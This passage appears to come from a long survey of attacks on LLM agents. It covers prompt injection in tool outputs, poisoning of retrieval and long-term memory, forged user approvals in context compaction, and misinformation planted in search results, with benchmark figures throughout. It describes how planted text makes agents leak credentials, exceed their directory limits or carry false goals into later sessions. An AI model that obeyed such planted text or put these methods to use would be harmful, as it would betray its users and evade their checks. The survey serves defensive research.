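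This protection is weaker than it looks, because facts change. The planted passage begins with what the model learned in training, that Greg Wise played Willoughby, and then states that the record has been corrected. Nothing the model learned in training can contradict an event that supposedly happened later. Developers add retrieval so that models can keep up with such events, and Lu and colleagues' test prompt, like many others, asked for answers based on the retrieved passages. A model that always relied on its training over retrieved text would resist ToxicRAG, but would also repeat outdated answers when the retrieved correction was genuine.

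Wording affects the second factor in the formula. In one rival method that Lu and colleagues tested, a fixed template declares the old answer outdated and states the new one. On Natural Questions, this succeeded 47% to 58% of the time, depending on the model. When a language model rewrote the template as more natural prose with the same claim, success rose to between 73% and 77%. An ideal reader should give little weight to how natural the prose is, because liars can write it as easily as honest writers.

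In their pilot runs, Park and colleagues also noticed that the most effective write-ups told a first-person story, included invented measurements, and named the correct approach before explaining why it had supposedly failed. That last device works much like the admission about older cast lists. Neither study measured the effect of each device separately, so it is unknown how much the admission adds.

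### Why a model obeys text in a document

An injected command can work without making any false claim about the world. All text reaches the model in one sequence, so the agent can mistake a stranger's words for part of its orders. Wang and colleagues describe the result as a competition for attention. When a language model computes the next token, each of its attention units gives every earlier token a weight, and these weights add up to one, so any weight on the attacker's text leaves less for the system prompt and everything else. Developers also train models to follow instructions wherever they appear in a conversation, and Wang and colleagues report that many attacks exploit a tendency to favour instructions that are recent or sound authoritative. An agent reads a web page after its system prompt and the user's request, so an attacker's instructions on that page are more recent than either.

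The model may also mistake the injected command for a requirement of the job. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a large benchmark of injection attacks on command-line agents, describes a run in which GPT-4o-mini had to fix insecure cryptography in a software project. A planted message in the output of its first command claimed that a security audit had blocked the work until somebody verified the cloud credentials. The agent repeated in its reasoning that it had to verify them first. It opened the credentials file, copied the contents into a file in the project, and went back to the cryptography.

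No such audit existed, so the planted text changed the agent's working objective by giving it a false belief about what its task required. Nguyen and colleagues think GPT-5, a much stronger model, often fails in a similar way because it mistakes injected instructions in files and tool outputs for legitimate prerequisites.

If attacks often succeed because the model mistakes who has authority, telling it whose instructions count should help. Nguyen and colleagues did this on a subset of tasks chosen because agents were especially vulnerable on them. They put the user's request in brackets, told the model to follow only the bracketed text, and repeated this after every tool result. Average attack success across five models fell from 58.2% to 14.3%. Labelling each tool result with its source, along with a shorter reminder, reduced it by 32.5 percentage points. However, the reminders are themselves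 commands, and may have worked partly because the model read them last, after the attacker's.

### Four degrees of change

Goal attacks differ in how much of the user's task the agent still does. In the mildest kind, the agent does what the user asked and also does something for the attacker, such as sending the names and email addresses of a project's contributors to an outside server. GPT-5's results in INFUSE are mostly of this kind. The benchmark's judge considered 26.3% of GPT-5's attacked runs compromised, and GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94.3% of all attacked runs. Even if every run that failed the task was compromised, 20.6% of attacked runs were both compromised and complete, which is more than three quarters of the compromised ones. A user who checked only whether the work was done would have missed nearly all of these.

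An attacker can also change the agent's plan, so that it still pursues the user's goal but in a way the attacker chose. For example, an agent that has to install packages might first add the attacker's server to its list of download sources. This degree of change is the easiest to confuse with a belief attack, because a belief attack can also change an agent's plans, as it did for Park and colleagues' agents. Correcting the facts, as with the false recall notice, can help tell the two apart.

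When an agent drops a constraint, it keeps its task but stops following a rule about how to do it. The instructions in INFUSE forbid the agent to reach outside its working directory. The agent that opened the cloud credentials broke that rule, though its task did not require opening them. The injection both added a step and overrode a limit, and many real attacks probably do the same, because attackers often want what the rules protect.

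In the most drastic change, the agent abandons the user's request for another task, or sometimes for no task at all. Nguyen and colleagues describe agents that read a planted business rule, accepted it as binding, and stopped working. Others stopped because a planted message falsely reported a missing or damaged file, so the attacker's false statement had the same effect as a command to stop. An agent that stops this way may look cautious, and a benchmark that rewarded refusals could count it as a success for the defender.

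### From InjecAgent to INFUSE

InjecAgent, published in 2024, was one of the first benchmarks for injected instructions in tool results. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) cites its finding that GPT-4, in a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls, followed the attacker's instructions 24% to 47% of the time. That figure is now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-4 is long out of date and InjecAgent simulated a single tool call, whereas a working agent may make hundreds.

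In INFUSE, the agent works through a whole task, issuing one command at a time inside an isolated container until it finishes or uses up its budget. Nguyen and colleagues combined 40 tasks, such as fixing bugs and writing documentation, with 56 attack scenarios. The attacks are meant to steal data (11 scenarios), manipulate data without permission (13), gain extra privileges (12), corrupt the system or disable its safeguards (10), or slip in harmful software packages (10). The team recorded 41,824 attacked runs with 19 models, including 26,220 without any defence.

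They scored attacks in two ways. A language model judged whether the planted text had influenced what the agent did or decided, and ordinary code checked for traces of a successful attack, such as a changed password file or a request to the attacker's server. The table shows results without defences for some of the models, using the judge's scores for task completion.

| Model | Compromised, according to the judge | Traces of the attack found | User's task completed, no attack | User's task completed, under attack |
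|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41.9% | 36.2% | 92.5% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.8% | 27.1% | 77.5% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 25.8% | 92.5% | 94.3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 25.7% | 18.4% | 67.5% | 63.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.0% | 13.9% | 45.0% | 36.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 19.6% | 92.5% | 87.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4% | 8.6% | 75.0% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 8.4% | 5.6% | 65.0% | 63.3% |
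| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | 11.4% | 62.5% | 42.5% |
| Average of all 19 models | 19.6% | 15.4% | 63.2% | 51.3% |

More capable models were not reliably more resistant. GPT-5 fell for three times as many attacks as the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate of successful attacks, but many of its runs ended early because they reached a spending limit, and Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating its score as evidence of robustness. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted most attacks but completed far fewer of its users' tasks when an attack was present, so the planted text did some damage even when the attack failed.

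The task mattered as much as the model. Averaged over models, attacks succeeded in 51.6% of runs on a technical writing task and 4.6% on an image-processing task. One of the security tasks had a rate of 49.1%, so working on security didn't make agents more careful. Nguyen and colleagues examined five tasks chosen for their high rates, and in all five the user's request all but required the agent to read files in which an attacker could plant text. This is a plausible explanation for the high rates, but they didn't test it against a comparison group of safer tasks.

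The true rates in this setting may be somewhat higher. People who reviewed a sample of runs thought the agent had complied with the attacker in 60 of them, and the judge had missed 24 of those, although the sample deliberately included many difficult cases. The rates may be lower in commercial products. Nguyen and colleagues repeated 456 successful combinations of model, task and attack in the coding tools Claude Code and Codex CLI, and only 22.4% succeeded again. Some of that drop would probably occur on any second try, because the selection favoured attacks that had succeeded partly by chance.

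Nguyen and colleagues wrote the 56 scenarios in INFUSE by hand and used the same ones against every model, so the rates measure attacks that were not adapted to the target. The models tested are also older or smaller than the flagship models of late 2026.

### What developers report about frontier models

OpenAI's own tests show a steep improvement in resistance to prompt injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that indirect injections against the three GPT-5.6 models succeeded between 2.94% and 3.77% of the time in August 2026, with the highest rate for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published a month later, reports that 99.79% of indirect attacks were resisted, up from 96.23%. The attack success rate therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of about 18. OpenAI has also dropped two older injection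 tests because recent models score too well on them.

The attacks in this test came from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to find successful attacks. OpenAI used the same approach to train Astra's defences, and had introduced this evaluation with GPT-5.6. The 0.21% therefore measures resistance to a capable but familiar kind of attacker, and doesn't establish how Astra would fare against one that had adapted to it. OpenAI did test Astra against attackers that were absent from its training and that adjusted to its replies over several turns, but those attackers were users seeking harmful help, and the tests didn't involve planted documents.

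Repeating an attack can matter as much as adapting it. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, in which the success rate depends heavily on the agent's environment and the number of attempts. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended reasoning on and no extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

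These numbers suggest that attacks almost never worked for some of the attacker's aims and worked readily for others. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 86% of the time, yet the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was lower than that. An average rate hides the difference between aims, and an attacker who can choose the aim will benefit from it.

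In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate so far on Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark, but that its results on coding and computer-use safety tests fell between those of two earlier models.

All of these figures concern malicious instructions. A model can become very good at ignoring such instructions without becoming any better at recognising false claims. Opus 4.6, for example, resisted every attempt in the restricted coding environment but believed seven of the eight false claims about recent vulnerabilities, though the two tests are too different for a direct comparison of rates.

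### Changing how carefully an agent reasons

The hesitant and overconfident documents that Zhou and Wang produced are harder to classify, because their facts are correct and they contain no instructions. In the main experiment, Zhou and Wang rewrote one of the five passages that an agent received with each question. A hesitant passage barely changed GPT-4.1's accuracy, which went from 84% to 83%, but the agent used about 4,300 tokens per question instead of 2,100. The effect was greater for an agent that reviews and criticises its own work, which went from 4,500 tokens to 13,100. It apparently repeated the passage's doubt in its own notes, then treated that doubt as a sign that its answer needed more checking.

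An overconfident passage had the opposite effect. On a test in which the agent has to decide whether claims are true, Qwen3 32B, an open model from Alibaba, used slightly fewer tokens and its accuracy fell from 72% to 55%. The agent stopped looking too early and reached wrong answers that the passage had not supplied.

Zhou and Wang also tried an injected instruction, a note that ordered the agent to reason with extreme caution. It raised GPT-4.1's token use to 3,900, slightly less than the change of tone did. A filter trained to detect injections flagged 99.2% of the documents with the note and none of the rewritten ones.

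A false belief that the records are fragmentary probably explains only part of the hesitant documents' effect, because one or two searches confirming the fact should have resolved the agent's doubt. In the run that Zhou and Wang traced step by step, the agent kept sending nearly the same query and expressing doubt in its written reasoning. They think the model imitates the tone of what it reads, so hesitant documents make its reasoning hesitant regardless of the search results.

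The evidence for this is thin. The trace is a single run that the researchers selected as typical, and they report a negative confidence score on a scale they define as having no negative values. In their appendix, they promise further details once the experiments are finished. Few others have examined the question, as only 2 of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed tried to make a system slow or unusable rather than make it do something wrong or reveal a secret.

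If the effect is real, the tests for false beliefs and foreign goals would largely miss it. The hesitant agent would usually give the right birth date for the film director, and it would name the user's task if asked what it was doing. The damage would be a larger bill for tokens, or a deadline missed because the agent was still checking.

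## How can a stored memory turn a false claim into a lasting goal?

In an example from Dash and colleagues, a web page tells an agent to remember that its user prefers to skip two-factor authentication, the extra check that protects an account when somebody has stolen the password. The user never expressed this preference. If the agent saves it, it will skip the check in later sessions too, even if it never opens the page again.

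For this to happen, the agent has to write the claim to long-term memory, a later session has to retrieve it, and the agent in that session has to act on it:

P(lasting effect) = P(written) × P(retrieved | written) × P(acted on | retrieved)

The formula for PoisonedRAG had no factor for writing because its attacker could add text directly to the document store. The first attacks on agent memory relied on similarly strong assumptions. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) describes two of them. AgentPoison (2024) showed that a planted memory could take over an agent's actions. In MINJA (2025), the attacker talked to the agent and tricked it into carrying out a malicious plan and saving it for reuse. Torres and colleagues object that these attackers need access either to the memory store or to the agent itself, which for a personal assistant would mean having the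 user's login. Their own attacker, like that of Dash and colleagues, can only leave text where the agent will read it.

### Four ways into memory

Dash and colleagues identify four channels through which agents write to long-term memory, which differ in what triggers the write and what determines the stored text.

In the simplest method, text in the context explicitly tells the agent to remember a statement, and the agent stores it as given. The line about two-factor authentication works this way. In a variant, the planted text tells the agent to store the statement when the user gives a common reply such as "yes", which the user is likely to do at some point for unrelated reasons.

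Many agents also have a system prompt that tells them to save whatever seems relevant or important, and the model decides what qualifies. An attacker can then use a statement that looks worth saving instead of a command. In another of Dash and colleagues' examples, a document on network administration says that re-entering one's password at a certain outside address is standard procedure for staying on the Wi-Fi. The agent saves this as network policy. An attacker can also imitate the agent's own notes by inventing a record of a past task, including the approach taken and a successful outcome.

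The third channel is compaction, in which an agent summarizes its context when the context is nearly full or a session ends. The model keeps what seems important and tends to treat repetition as a sign of importance, so an attacker can repeat a claim in several wordings. The attacker also has some control over the timing, because a document of the right length can fill the context and trigger the summary while the planted claim is still there.

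Finally, after finishing an unfamiliar task, some agents save the steps as a skill that they load whenever a similar task comes up. If planted text added a step to the original task, the skill will include that step. Some agents also revise their skills after each use and treat every step that ran without an error as confirmed. Dash and colleagues warn that later steps may come to depend on the attacker's step, which would make it harder to remove. Their experiments checked only one follow-up session, so they did not measure this.

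### What MPBench found

To compare these channels, Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark with 3,240 test cases. In each case, an agent does an ordinary task, such as handling email or running a script, using material that contains planted text. A language model then checks whether the agent's memory contains the planted instruction or a paraphrase of it. If so, a new session begins with a related request, and the test records whether the planted text affects the agent's response. The team tested two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using the open model GPT-OSS-120B. The table's "acted on later" columns cover only the cases in which the agent had stored the text.

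| Planted text | OpenClaw: written | OpenClaw: acted on later | HERMES: written | HERMES: acted on later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command to remember something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Command that waits for the user's "yes" | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Claim repeated so that a summary keeps it | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| False fact that looks worth saving | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
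| False record of a past task | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| Extra step in a reusable procedure | Not supported | Not supported | 58.3% | 61.7% |
| Average | 34.25% | 17.4% | 66.67% | 64.7% |

HERMES stored planted text about twice as often as OpenClaw, and the gap widens when later use is included. Multiplying the storage rate by the rate of later use for each kind of text, then averaging the results, gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES.

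Dash and colleagues attribute the difference to how freely each agent writes to and reads from its memory. HERMES has a looser retention policy, and it condenses its memory once the text reaches 2,200 characters, a limit an attacker can easily push it past. It also copies its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, so a poisoned entry appears alongside the developer's rules even when it is irrelevant. OpenClaw reads its memory only when the model calls a search tool. The features that make HERMES easier to poison are meant to help it with long projects, where an agent that saves little and seldom checks its notes would keep forgetting things.

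An agent's policy on what to save to memory matters most for claims that contain no command. OpenClaw stored 8.3% of the false facts and HERMES stored 64.5%, but their rates were much closer for commands that wait for a "yes". Saving anything that looks useful therefore mainly increases an agent's exposure to false statements, which are also the entries that detectors of injected commands miss most often.

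The two agents differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one setting. Both ran on the same model. In the email, Slack and web cases, the agent received the planted text directly instead of fetching it with a tool, and the text came in a block labelled as untrusted outside data, a warning that real agents often don't get.

### Stored claims that act as goals

Most false memories have a limited effect. Karunanidhi's false playlist count can mislead an agent only when somebody asks about playlists. But a false claim about how the agent should act can affect every task of a certain kind.

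| Subject of the stored claim | Example | Effect on later tasks |
|---|---|---|
| What the user prefers | The user likes to skip two-factor authentication | The agent skips the check |
| What the company requires | All client emails must include a certain outside address | The agent copies the attacker in on its emails |
| Which source to trust | A certain company is a trusted source | The agent gives more weight to what that company publishes |
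| How the agent did a task before | An invented record of a successful task | The agent repeats the recorded steps |

All four entries are claims, but they act as goals because they change the agent's working objective. A user could correct the first entry by saying "I never asked for that", but would first need to know that the entry exists.

Torres and colleagues tested such claims on a simulated office assistant. In their main example, an email claims that a colleague's address has changed. The agent stores the new address and later sends the attacker a message that the user meant for the colleague. This is a persistent belief attack. Another email says that, under a new workflow for a client's account, every outgoing message must include an outside address for record-keeping. Once the agent has stored this, it has an extra aim in every email it writes, even though it has only acquired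 a false belief about company practice.

The experiment covered 16 attack scenarios, five memory designs and four models, with five repetitions. Each agent started with memories of five ordinary working days. On average, the agents stored the planted claim about 98% of the time, and the attack activated about 60% of the time when the user later made the request the attacker had anticipated. The rates were lowest, at 28% to 63%, for ExpeL, which stores past sequences of actions. Torres and colleagues think this is because the model treats ExpeL's memories as examples rather than authoritative facts.

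Polite, descriptive emails worked about as well as orders for several purposes, but they were much worse at getting agents to exceed limits the user had set, such as never sending an email without review. The agents seem to have treated a politely described practice as optional when it conflicted with a rule. That fits the limit on belief attacks, which have the most influence when the false claim doesn't conflict with the user's existing instructions.

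Torres and colleagues also tried AgentDojo's standard injection text. The agents stored it about as often as the tailored emails, but it took effect later in at most 16.7% of cases, mainly because the agents seldom retrieved it for later requests. The tailored emails were written to resemble a request the user was likely to make. A claim that an agent will need for a routine task is therefore more likely to have a lasting effect than a dramatic command unrelated to the user's requests.

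### Companies already do this

Some businesses use the same method for marketing. Microsoft (2026) found companies hiding instructions in the "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. The button's link opens an AI assistant with a prompt that requests a summary and also asks the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft found more than 50 different prompts like this, from 31 companies in 14 industries, and calls the practice AI recommendation poisoning. These were attempts, and the assistants may not have saved the instructions.

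According to Help Net Security's *That “summarize with AI” button might be manipulating you*, if an assistant does save such an entry, the entry can influence later conversations unrelated to the page the user wanted to summarise, including ones about health, finance and security.

The two requests work differently. "Recommend this company first" is a standing preference, like the injected 60 points for supplier B. "This company is a trusted source" is a claim, but storing it can make the assistant give more weight to everything the company publishes afterwards. Suppose the assistant starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the company's product is safe, and believes the company is twice as likely to call the product safe if it is safe than if it isn't. Reading the company's statement that the product is safe then raises the probability to 67%. If the stored claim makes the assistant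 believe the company is 20 times as likely, the same statement raises the probability to 95%.

When the user clicks the button, the company's prompt reaches the assistant as the user's own message, not as part of a retrieved page. An assistant that obeyed only its user and ignored instructions in outside content could therefore still save the entry.

### How a summary loses the source

In the other attacks, the agent could in principle notice that a claimed preference came from a web page. Once the agent has rewritten the claim as a memory, the information about its source may be gone. Xu, Xiao and colleagues call this laundering in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (July 2026). In their example, an outside page suggests resuming a certain workflow when setting up monitoring. The memory records this as the user's own workflow, so it now looks like the user's habit.

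Xu and colleagues split each test into two tasks. In the first, the agent reads outside material and a language model condenses it into a memory. In the second, the agent retrieves that memory while doing something else and may take a risky action, such as making a purchase or changing a password. The attack succeeds if the agent takes the action without the user having requested or confirmed it. They separately measured the laundering rate, the share of attacks after which the memory presented outside content as the user's history, an established workflow or something the user had confirmed.

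| Model writing the memory | Test set | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | Synthetic cases | 28 of 30 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Cases based on AgentDojo | 47 of 96 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Cases based on AgentDojo | 8 of 96 |
| Mistral 7B | Simulated websites | 18 of 20 |

The smallest of these models shows why both rates need to be measured. Only 8 of the 96 attacks on it succeeded, but 95 left a laundered memory behind. A developer who checked only for harmful actions would have concluded that the agent was fairly safe, even though its memory was filling up with strangers' suggestions attributed to the user.

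Storing the outside text word for word let every attack succeed in the comparisons on synthetic and AgentDojo cases, so rewriting it did not make the attacks more successful. Laundering is dangerous because it removes the suspicious wording that a filter or a person might recognise, leaving a memory that resembles any other note about the user. The models in the table are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and the prompt for writing memories did not ask them to keep track of sources, so newer systems may do better.

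### A forged approval

Coding agents face the same problem within a single long task, because they have to summarise their own conversation to keep working. *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) traces one form of it to the harness rather than the model. Some harnesses turn the conversation into a single text before summarising it, with a label before each message to show who is speaking. They don't alter identical labels in files or web pages. An attacker can therefore put a line on a web page that begins with the user's label, and the summarising model has no reliable way to distinguish it from something the user typed. Other harnesses keep the speaker's role in a separate field, which text on a web page can't change.

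The forged line said that the user had already reviewed and approved a setup script, which in fact came from the attacker. Dabirsiaghi tested it on the summarising code and prompts of nine coding agents, with 15 runs per agent, five on each of three models. Of the five agents that use written labels, pi, opencode and Aider recorded the approval as the user's own in all 15 runs, OpenHands in 14 and Cline in 13. The four agents with separate role fields (Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and Continue) never did. In a related test with pi, adding the forged label raised the share of runs in which the planted text passed as the user's from 6% to 87%.

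A false approval is a belief about what the user did, but it lifts a constraint, much as a false report of a manager's approval would for the purchasing agent. Dabirsiaghi also tested a false prohibition. The summary contained a rule against touching a folder with login code, and a fresh agent then received a task that required editing a file in that folder. The agent's plan avoided the file in 92% of 48 runs, compared with 98% when the rule had come from the user and 6% when there was no rule. An attacker could use a false prohibition to keep an agent that reviews code away from a planted security hole.

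The agents were less willing to act on the false approval than on the false prohibition. In a session of about 26,000 tokens, the agent ran the attacker's script in all five runs. In a session of about 263,000 tokens, it ran the script in only two of five, although the approval was in the summary every time. A genuine approval produced the same results, which suggests that the agent had become more cautious about running scripts in general, rather than detecting the forgery.

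Dabirsiaghi tried the whole attack on pi itself, with a scripted user. Before the summary, the agent inspected the script and refused to run it. After the summary, the user only asked what was next, and the agent ran the script in three of six sessions. In five matching sessions without the forged line, it never ran the script after the summary. One recorded summary kept all of the agent's security concerns about the script but added that the user had now approved it, which turned the agent's refusal into a plan to run it.

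In another session, the agent falsely believed that the user had approved the script but still declined to run it. A further experiment used conversations in which the agent had already examined the script and recorded its objections. In 40 runs with forged text, the script ran once, and the summary nearly always kept the objections. The agent was usually protected by this record of its own reasoning, not by recognising the forged line. The samples are all small, especially in the live test, but the difference between the two kinds of harness is too large to be chance.

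Summarising again does not remove a planted claim once it is in a summary. When Dabirsiaghi had models compact the same conversation five times, a planted claim in the first summary was still in the last.

### When the summary replaces the request

Even if a harness keeps roles separate while the summary is being made, it still has to give the finished summary a role. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) examined this step in November in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*. In all 1,108 automatic compactions they recorded in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, the harness inserted the summary as a message from the user. Codex had resisted the forged approval because it keeps roles separate while making the summary, but it then gives the model's finished text the user's role.

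A defence called Progent reads the user's latest message, works out which tool calls the request justifies, and blocks the rest. After the agent's conversation history is compacted, the summary becomes the latest user message. Fei and colleagues describe a banking agent whose user asks about spending in March. One of the transactions contains an instruction to pay the attacker, and Progent blocks the payment because a question about spending doesn't justify one. The summary then lists the blocked payment as unfinished business. When Progent draws up new permissions from the summary, the only payment it allows is the one to the attacker.

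To test whether the summary's wording or its position was responsible, Fei and colleagues placed the same summaries in different roles. The new permissions named the attacker's account in 16 of 30 cases when the summary was in the user's position, and in none of 28 when the same text was presented as a tool result. The attacker's account was treated as part of what the user wanted only because of where the harness had put the text.

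In one test, the attacker injected no command. The user told the agent the landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The notice, written by the attacker, gave a different account number as plain information. After the compaction, the user asked the agent to pay this month's rent. When GPT-4o drew up permissions from the summary, they allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases, or 91%. With the newer GPT-5.5, the rate was 59%. With permissions based on the user's own words, it was zero for both models. Fei and colleagues then let an agent act on the summary under the permissions drawn from it, and the agent paid the attacker in 33 of 80 cases.

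A false statement works better here than an injected instruction because the summarising model is less likely to flag it. In tests with GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5, 219 of the 220 summaries that kept an account number from an injected instruction also marked it as suspicious. When the account number appeared as ordinary data, the models mostly left it unmarked. Account numbers are normal in rent notices, so a false one doesn't stand out the way an instruction to pay a stranger does in a bank statement.

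The 91% applies to Progent when it writes new permissions for each request, not as its developers normally use it. Their version sets permissions once, at the start of a session, so a later summary can't change them in this way. Fei and colleagues made the change because fixed permissions were too restrictive for long sessions. Agents finished the second of two tasks in 7 of 60 sessions with fixed permissions and in 41 of 60 with new ones. The laundered request lasts only as long as the session, unless the agent saves it to long-term memory.

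### How long does a planted goal last?

Most of these studies looked at one later task or session. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), also from November, followed a single planted text through many. Its benchmark has 155 sequences of tasks adapted from AgentDojo. Each task runs in a new session with a fresh context, but the agent can carry information over through its memory system. The planted text appeared once, in a tool result during the first session, unless the researchers chose a later point. An attacker might, for example, write that the user prefers all invoices to go to an outside address as well.

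The team compared five memory systems, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the main model. A-MEM stores linked notes, Graphiti stores a graph of relations between people and things, and Mem0 stores a list of extracted facts. Letta has several levels of memory, one of them always in the context. Memora links short facts to fuller records of the sessions they came from. The table shows the share of later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. Its last column shows the share of runs with a full memory in which this happened at least once.

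| Memory system | Unoptimised text | Optimised text | Memory already holds about 50 conversations | At least once in a run, with those conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 21.0% | 44.0% | 4.7% | 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 7.8% | 9.3% | 1.5% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 15.3% | 46.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 7.9% | 21.0% | 2.6% | 21.8% |
| Memora | 20.4% | 29.8% | 5.3% | 45.2% |

The unoptimised attacks thus succeeded in about 8% to 21% of later tasks. Torres and colleagues report a much higher rate, 60%, but they tested each memory with a request chosen to trigger it, while Yang and colleagues counted every later task in the sequence.

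The memory systems usually stored the planted text. Four of them stored the unoptimised version, or at least part of its meaning, in at least about 98% of runs, and Mem0 did so in 61%. The systems differed much more in how often they retrieved it. A-MEM retrieved it in 90% of later tasks and Graphiti in 33%. In one banking run, Graphiti had stored the planted text word for word, but its search returned only short facts about relations, none of which included the text. Even after retrieval, the agent carried out the attack only about a quarter of the time, or 14% with Mem0.

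For the optimised attacks, a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, repeatedly rewrote the planted text, using a description of the memory system and the results of trial runs. This helped most with Letta, where success after retrieval rose from 24% to 64%. The unoptimised text had worked best in the session where the agent first read it, but the optimised text worked better in later sessions in all five systems. With Letta, it succeeded in 26% of first sessions and 46% of later tasks. This shift was expected, because the optimiser had selected for later success, but it shows that an agent can behave well while reading a poisoned page and still act on it in a later session.

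When an agent acts on a poisoned memory, it may also save a record of what it did, and that record can carry the attacker's aim into further sessions. Such records made up some or all of the poisoned material in 28% of poisoned retrievals with the unoptimised text and 50% with the optimised text, averaged over the five systems. Yang and colleagues suggest that several memories supporting the same aim make it look like an established requirement, though they didn't test this separately. By then, the agent's records of its own behaviour also support the false claim, so deleting the original entry would not be enough.

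In longer sequences that mixed all four kinds of work, the effect faded for most systems as more sessions passed. The exception was Letta, where the attack still succeeded in about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later. Part of Letta's memory is always in the context, so an entry stored there doesn't have to be selected from among other memories.

This advantage disappeared in the final experiment, where the agent's memory held about 50 ordinary conversations before the attack began. The success rate, apparently still with optimised texts, was between 0% and 5.3%, and Letta's rate fell from the highest to zero. Some of the drop from the earlier columns occurs because these sequences mix different kinds of work, which gives the attack fewer suitable occasions. But the rates were also lower than in the same mixed sequences without the conversations. For A-MEM and Memora, the share of tasks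 in which the agent retrieved the poisoned text fell by more than 30 percentage points, so ordinary memories were crowding it out, just as planted text can crowd out true memories.

A rate of 5% per task can still mean a high risk for the user, because an attacker who wants to leak a password or empty an account needs to succeed only once. With Memora, the agent carried out the attacker's aim at least once in 45% of the runs, even with the 50 conversations in memory.

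## Do benchmarks show that an agent which resists one attack resists the other?

To find out whether agents that resist injected commands also resist false claims, researchers have to run both attacks on the same agents and score them the same way. Few benchmarks do this, and the closest is a set of tests for agents that search the web.

### Search agents that read one bad page

Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) used language models to generate the 300 test cases in *SafeSearch*. In each case, a user asks a harmless question and the search tool adds one unreliable website to the genuine results. There are 60 cases for each of five risks: injected instructions, misinformation, advertising, biased answers and harmful output. Every agent sees the same planted page in a given case. A language model checks the agent's final answer for signs that the page had its intended effect, and human reviewers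 agreed with its verdicts more than 95% of the time.

In September 2025, the team tested 15 models in two setups. In the search workflow, the model receives the search results for the user's exact question. With tool calling, the model chooses its own searches, up to three. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded against eight of the models.

| Model | Injection, search workflow | Misinformation, search workflow | Injection, tool calling | Misinformation, tool calling |
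|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.0% | 35.6% | 0.0% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.1% | 43.9% | 1.1% | 10.1% |
| o4-mini | 25.6% | 76.1% | 16.1% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.7% | 92.8% | 21.1% | 83.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, July 2025 update | 63.3% | 23.8% | 63.3% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.6% | 75.0% | 69.3% | 76.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.7% | 97.2% | 69.4% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.1% | 93.9% | 81.1% | 81.1% |
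| Average of all 15 models | 60.8% | 78.3% | 51.2% | 66.9% |

Dong and colleagues don't report the correlation between the two success rates, but it can be calculated from their figures. Ranking the 15 models by each rate gives a rank correlation of 0.63 in the search workflow and 0.70 with tool calling, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. So models that resisted injections also tended to resist misinformation. The estimate is rough, because with 15 models a correlation of 0.63 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.9. It also depends heavily on GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, which are closely related and did well on everything. Without them, the correlations fall to 0.49 and 0.54.

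Some models clearly resisted one attack but not the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the fourth most resistant model to injections in both setups, but it repeated the misinformation in 84% to 93% of cases. The updated Qwen3-235B had one of the lowest misinformation rates but a middling injection rate. In the search workflow, the update cut its misinformation rate by 64 points, from 88.3%, but its injection rate by only 20 points, from 83.3%.

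Changing the software around the model also affected the two attacks differently. Dong and colleagues ran five of the models in a deep research setup, which splits the question into parts, searches, reviews the results and then writes an answer. Between tool calling and this setup, their average injection rate fell from 59% to 10.5%, while their average misinformation rate fell only from 68% to 57%. For GPT-5-mini, the misinformation rate rose from 10.1% to 35.6%.

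The higher averages for misinformation don't prove that it is the more dangerous attack. Dong and colleagues kept only cases where a weak model, Qwen3-8B, fell for the planted page and behaved well without it. This filter kept 6.8% of the candidate injection cases and 18.9% of the misinformation cases, so the averages partly reflect the filter. The questions and the intended harms also differ between the categories. The planted events always come after the models' training, so a model has little to check a false claim against.

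### Two routes to the same tool

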